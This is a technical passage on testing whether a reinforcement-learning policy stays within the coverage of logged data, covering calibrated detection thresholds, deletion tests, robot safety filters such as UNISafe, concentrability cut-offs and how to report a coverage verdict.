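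A flagged run isn't necessarily outside the data's coverage. Seo and colleagues argue that they can reliably classify a transition scoring above their threshold as out-of-distribution because such scores are rare in familiar data. That follows only if the detector flags unfamiliar transitions much more often than familiar ones, which calibration doesn't test.

A calibrated threshold can also cause the check to flag behaviour that is rare in the data but not missing from it. In the running example, 5% of logged episodes go right. With one-hot features, the maximum elliptical score is about 0.01 for an episode that goes left and about 0.045 for one that goes right and takes the safe action. If at least ten of the 199 held-out episodes went right, the threshold, which is the 190th smallest score, is about 0.045, and the policy that goes right and takes the safe action passes. If fewer than ten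 did, the threshold is about 0.01 and the check flags every run of that policy, even though the data contain roughly 490 relevant records. The probability that at least ten went right is about 54%, so the policy is only slightly more likely to pass than to be flagged.

When a score has a direct meaning, it is better to choose the threshold from the required accuracy. For example, a threshold of 0.1 corresponds to about 100 records. The held-out trajectories are then used to measure the false-alarm rate at that threshold, which is about 0.1% here. For scores without a direct meaning, such as ensemble disagreement, calibration is the main option.

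Conformal calibration can also control missed detections, but only with examples of what the detector should catch. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a robot's safety threshold on recorded trajectories in which a bottle spilled, so that the robot switches to a backup controller before most spills. Calibrating a coverage detector this way would require runs that leave the log's coverage, and the log contains none.

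### Deletion tests

An analyst can create such runs by removing part of the log and checking whether the method notices.

1. Choose a region or an action that the log contains, and remove every trajectory that includes it.
2. Retrain everything on the remaining data, including the encoder, the dynamics model and the detector, and calibrate the threshold again.
3. Choose policies that need the deleted part, such as one that always takes the deleted action.
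4. Run the complete check on these policies and count how many it accepts.

Retraining the features takes a lot of compute, but the test is misleading without it. Suppose an encoder trained on the full log learned to separate the risky and safe actions at B. If the analyst deletes the risky records but keeps the encoder, the risky action scores 1 and the check rejects the policy. An encoder that never saw the risky action might merge it with the safe one and give it a score of 0.045. The check would then miss the risky action, and testing with the original encoder would hide that failure.

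It also helps to repeat the procedure after deleting the same number of randomly chosen trajectories. The check should still accept the policies it accepted with the full log. If it rejects them, it is responding to the smaller amount of data and not to the gap in coverage.

Seo and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The training data were 1,000 trajectories that never entered the failure region, which was two strips along the edges of the map. Because the true dynamics were known, they could compute which states were unsafe and compare these with their filter's classifications.

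| Score and threshold | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement, calibrated threshold | 5% | 7% |
| Same score, threshold raised by 0.3 | 56% | 1% |
| Same score, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 3% | 15% |
| Density of state and action, calibrated threshold | 12% | 2% |
| Density of state only, calibrated threshold | 44% | 1% |

All three thresholds were calibrated on the same held-out data, but the share of unsafe states accepted ranged from 5% to 44%. The score based only on the state did worst, probably because the model predicted familiar-looking states after unfamiliar actions. The second row shows how quickly false acceptances can increase when a threshold is slightly too high. These figures describe the whole safety filter, which also rejects states from which the car can no longer avoid the strips. They also come from a single, simple gap.

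### How many gaps to test

Suppose an analyst tests 59 uncovered policies and the check flags all of them. If the true false-acceptance rate were 5% or more, the probability of this result would be at most 0.95^59, or 4.8%, so the analyst can claim a rate below 5% with 95% confidence. With 58 policies, the probability would be 5.1%, which is slightly too high to support the claim. If the check accepts one policy, the same claim requires 93 tests. Claiming a rate below 1% requires 299 tests with no acceptances.

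The calculation assumes independent tests. If 59 policies all rely on the same deleted action, the detector will probably catch nearly all of them or nearly none. The analyst therefore needs 59 different gaps, and the strictest version of the test requires retraining for each one. Deleting several unrelated regions at once saves computation, but those tests then use the same encoder, so its mistakes can affect all of them. An analyst who adjusts the threshold after seeing the results needs a fresh set of gaps to test the new threshold.

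Even 59 successes may overstate how well the method detects real gaps, because constructed gaps may be easier to detect. An analyst can delete only what the behaviour policy did, whereas real gaps contain what the policy avoided, sometimes because of danger. People also tend to delete regions they can easily name. In the running example, removing every episode that goes right would leave a large and obvious hole, but the gap that matters might be a single action at B that looks much like another. Finally, whoever chose the sensors and the network had the full log, so the inputs probably include whatever distinguishes the deleted region, but nobody checked this for regions that were never logged.

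Deleting rare actions that closely resemble common ones makes the test harder and more realistic. Reporting results separately for large and small gaps shows whether detection gets worse as gaps get smaller. The resulting rate applies only to gaps like those tested, and it isn't the probability that a particular policy is outside the data's coverage and went undetected.

### Two safety filters that use calibrated thresholds

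A safety filter monitors a robot and replaces actions that could lead to failure. UNISafe, a method by Seo and colleagues, also treats actions with unpredictable consequences as failures. It trains a world model on logged data, then trains five or ten networks to predict the model's next code. Its uncertainty score is the entropy of the networks' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. The score is zero if all the networks predict the same distribution, however noisy that distribution is. UNISafe then uses reinforcement learning inside the world model to find a backup policy that avoids the types of failure recorded in the data and any transition whose uncertainty score is above the threshold.

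In a simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Seo and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 100 trajectories and tested 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Recorded failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The UNISafe filter was tested on a real robot playing Jenga, with its threshold calibrated on only 30 trajectories. In replays of 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, the tower collapsed 8% of the time with UNISafe and 82% of the time with a filter that used only recorded failures.

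The benefit of the uncertainty score depended on how much the log was missing. In another version of the car task, when the data contained only careful driving, UNISafe had a balanced accuracy of 0.84, while the filter without an uncertainty score had 0.50, no better than chance. With 500 random trajectories added, both reached 0.97.

These results are good evidence that the score is useful, but a 5% false-alarm rate doesn't imply a 5% failure rate. Seo and colleagues say that their guarantee covers only the detection component, and that the model can be wrong about a transition even when the detector classifies it as familiar.

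Cao and Bansal tested UNISafe in the slippery-road experiment described earlier, and its score remained below the calibrated threshold until the car crashed. Their own filter, which tracks the distance between predicted and observed codes, considers all codes within some radius of the next prediction and acts on the most dangerous one. After each step, it updates a target error rate:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

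where err_t is 1 if the latest prediction error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adaptation. An error outside the radius lowers the target and so enlarges the next radius, up to a maximum that they calibrate on held-out trajectories.

Cao and Bansal prove that, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of T steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ).

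Here α_cal is the permitted share of calibration failures, and α_traj is the share of steps in a normal trajectory that may exceed the maximum radius. The real-robot settings were 30 calibration trajectories, α = 0.2, λ = 0.05, and α_cal = α_traj = 0.25. With these settings, the theorem guarantees only that, with a probability of 75%, the error exceeds the radius on at most 62 of 100 steps.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. The robot had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful attempts under three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, their filter rescued twice as many failed attempts as the best competing filter.

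UNISafe had the opposite problem in a simulation of an arm placing an object on a shelf. With altered timing in the model or its observations, it had the fewest failures, but it flagged states so often that the robot frequently stalled. The same calibration procedure produced too few alarms in one task and too many in another. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover trajectories that differ from the calibration data, so these results don't contradict it.

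Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their theorem assumes deployment and calibration trajectories are exchangeable, and that this may be false if the filter takes recovery actions missing from the calibration set. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) adds that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate a robot can also break the assumption. Calibrating under this assumption remains standard practice. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) also calibrates on held-out familiar trajectories and assumes that the test trajectory is exchangeable with them.

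The exchangeability assumption fails almost by definition for a new policy, because if its trajectories were exchangeable with the logged ones, it would not need a coverage check. The calibrated flag rate can still serve as a baseline for the new policy's runs. If the baseline is 5%, flags in 60% of the runs would suggest that the policy leaves the data's coverage, but flags in 8% would mean little, given the uncertainty in the baseline.

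### Validation with known answers

An experimenter can use a simulator to validate a method against the truth. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol for the related problem of choosing which candidate model to trust when evaluating a policy. The experimenter picks one simulator as the true environment, generates a log from it with a behaviour policy, and gives a selection method the log and a list of candidate simulators. The method's error is the difference between a policy's value in the selected simulator and its value in the true one.

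They applied the protocol to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 15 candidates that differed in either gravity or the amount of random noise. Each log held 3,200 transitions. They calculated each candidate's prediction for a logged state and action by averaging 128 simulated runs from that point. This avoids training a value function, which could add errors.

Liu and colleagues varied coverage by mixing data from the queried policy with data from a second policy. They had trained the second policy in a very different environment so that its data would cover little of what the queried policy does. Most selection methods became less accurate as the share of data from the queried policy fell.

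In another experiment, all the data came from policies with poor coverage, and no selection method did well consistently. The paper's own method, which was generally the most reliable, did worse than random selection in one environment. It is therefore risky to choose a model by its fit to the log when coverage is poor, and also risky to use the chosen model to decide whether coverage is poor.

The mixing experiment could also validate a coverage check. If a share x of the log comes from the queried policy, the density ratio can't exceed 1/x anywhere. A share of 10% therefore guarantees a C_π of at most 10, and a log of 3,200 transitions would contain about 320 from the policy itself. The experimenter can lower the share step by step, record the share at which the check starts rejecting the policy, and compare it with the share at which the value estimates become inaccurate.

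### Fixed cut-offs for the concentrability coefficient

Steier suggests cut-offs for an estimate of the concentrability coefficient. Below 30, an analyst can use pessimistic methods. Between 30 and 100, they should also evaluate the resulting policy before using it. Above 100, they should not try to improve the policy from the data. Steier introduces the numbers with the word "say" and gives no derivation or experiment to support them.

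The main problem is that these cut-offs don't depend on the size of the log, n, whereas the error bounds depend on C_π/n. Liu and colleagues prove a similar bound that uses the average density ratio instead of the largest one. The results below come from applying the cut-offs to the running example with different log sizes.

| Episodes (n) | C_π | Relevant episodes (n/C_π) | Result of the cut-offs |
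|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 | 15 | Accept |
| 10,000 | 20 | 500 | Accept |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | Reject |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Reject |

The first and last results are hard to defend. The cut-offs make sense for logs of a particular size. If an analyst needs about 100 relevant episodes, a limit of 30 suits a log of 3,000 episodes and a limit of 100 suits a log of 10,000. Setting a minimum for n/C_π would be simpler. Either way, the analyst needs an estimate of C_π, which can be far too low when data are missing entirely.

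Steier also proposes a more detailed test. At every step, the effective sample size must be at least 200, the 99th percentile of the estimated density ratios at most 30, and the 95th percentile of the squared elliptical scores at most 0.5. Steier describes these values as practical defaults and lists a test with controlled error rates as an open problem.

The test evaluates all three quantities only at logged state-action pairs, so it can fail to detect that a policy takes an action missing from the log. Suppose the running example's log has no risky actions, and the classifier that estimates the ratios gives each of the 500 safe records at B a ratio of 0.01 and every other second-step record 0. The effective sample size is 500, since it doesn't depend on the scale of the ratios, and the 99th percentile is 0.01. The elliptical scores are also low. The 500 first-step records that go right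 have a ratio of 20, which also passes. The test would therefore accept a policy that always takes the unlogged action. The average second-step ratio would reveal the mistake, because it is 0.0005 instead of 1, but the test doesn't include it.

Steier illustrates the test with a small grid world. A log of 5,000 random episodes fails on all three measures, with an effective sample size of 74. Adding 200 targeted episodes raises the effective sample size to 312, and the log passes. The example explains the procedure well, but it doesn't compare the verdicts with the policy's true performance, so it provides no evidence for the particular limits.

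### Stating the verdict

A defensible test needs to allow three verdicts (within coverage, outside coverage or inconclusive), because the evidence often can't settle whether the policy is covered. The analyst first chooses the highest exit probability to tolerate, then calculates upper and lower bounds on the policy's exit probability that allow for model error and sampling error.

- **Covered:** the upper limit is at or below the tolerance.
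- **Not covered:** the lower limit is above the tolerance.
- **Undecided:** the tolerance lies between the limits.

In the earlier example, with a slack of 0.1 for model error and a tolerance of 5%, the verdict is "undecided" if 3% of simulated runs leave the known region and "not covered" if 40% do. When the verdict for the whole run is undecided, we can often still reach one for part of it. With an error of 0.002 per step, the slack over the first ten steps is 0.02, so if 1% of runs leave by then, the policy is covered for those ten steps.

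When the known region comes from a learned detector, these limits don't account for the pairs the detector misses. A verdict of "covered" should then come with the deletion test results, including the number and kinds of gaps tested.

The verdict should also specify where the policy first leaves the known region and which assumptions the result relies on. For the three-step variant of the running example with ten logged risky actions, it could look like this:

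| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Not covered, at a tolerance of 5% |
| Estimated exit probability | 100% |
| First exit | Step 2, risky action in state B |
| Records at the exit | About 10, with a required minimum of 100 |
| Later steps | Not assessed |
| Assumptions | The next state depends only on the current state and action; the environment has not changed since logging; records of one action provide no information about another |

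The last assumption makes the check stricter. Someone with good reason to think that the two actions work alike could drop it and reach a different verdict. For a verdict of "covered", the corresponding assumption might be that the feature map separates all actions with different effects. If that assumption is wrong, the verdict may be a false acceptance, so readers need to see the assumption stated.

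### After a negative verdict

One option is to abstain, neither deploying the policy nor reporting a single number for its value. The analyst can still report a value interval that allows for any outcome after the policy leaves the data's coverage. If the interval's lower end is above the current policy's value, the new policy may be worth using despite the gap in coverage.

Another option is to restrict the policy to what the log covers, such as by replacing the risky action with the safe one. Steier suggests moving the policy closer to the behaviour policy. Following the queried policy in 5% of episodes and the behaviour policy in the rest would lower C_π from 1,000 to about 51. But a restricted policy is a new policy, so it needs its own check. It also loses any advantage the excluded actions would have had.

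The restriction can also take effect while the policy is running. Seo and colleagues describe a rule that replaces an unsafe or unfamiliar action with the backup policy's action. If that action is also too uncertain, the robot stops and asks a human for help, so the rule only works where stopping is safe.

The third option is to collect more data at the point where the policy leaves the known region. Reaching 100 records of the risky action takes about 90 more. The behaviour policy takes that action in one episode out of 1,000, so it would need about 90,000 episodes, whereas the queried policy would need only 90. But each of those 90 episodes carries the risk that the log was too small to measure. At the upper limit of 26% calculated earlier for ten records without an accident, 90 episodes would result in about 23 accidents. If that is unacceptable, the trials need a safe setting, such as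 a test track, and evidence that the results carry over to real use. The analyst must then retrain the models and repeat the check, because the new records may lead to states, such as C, from which the log contains no further transitions.
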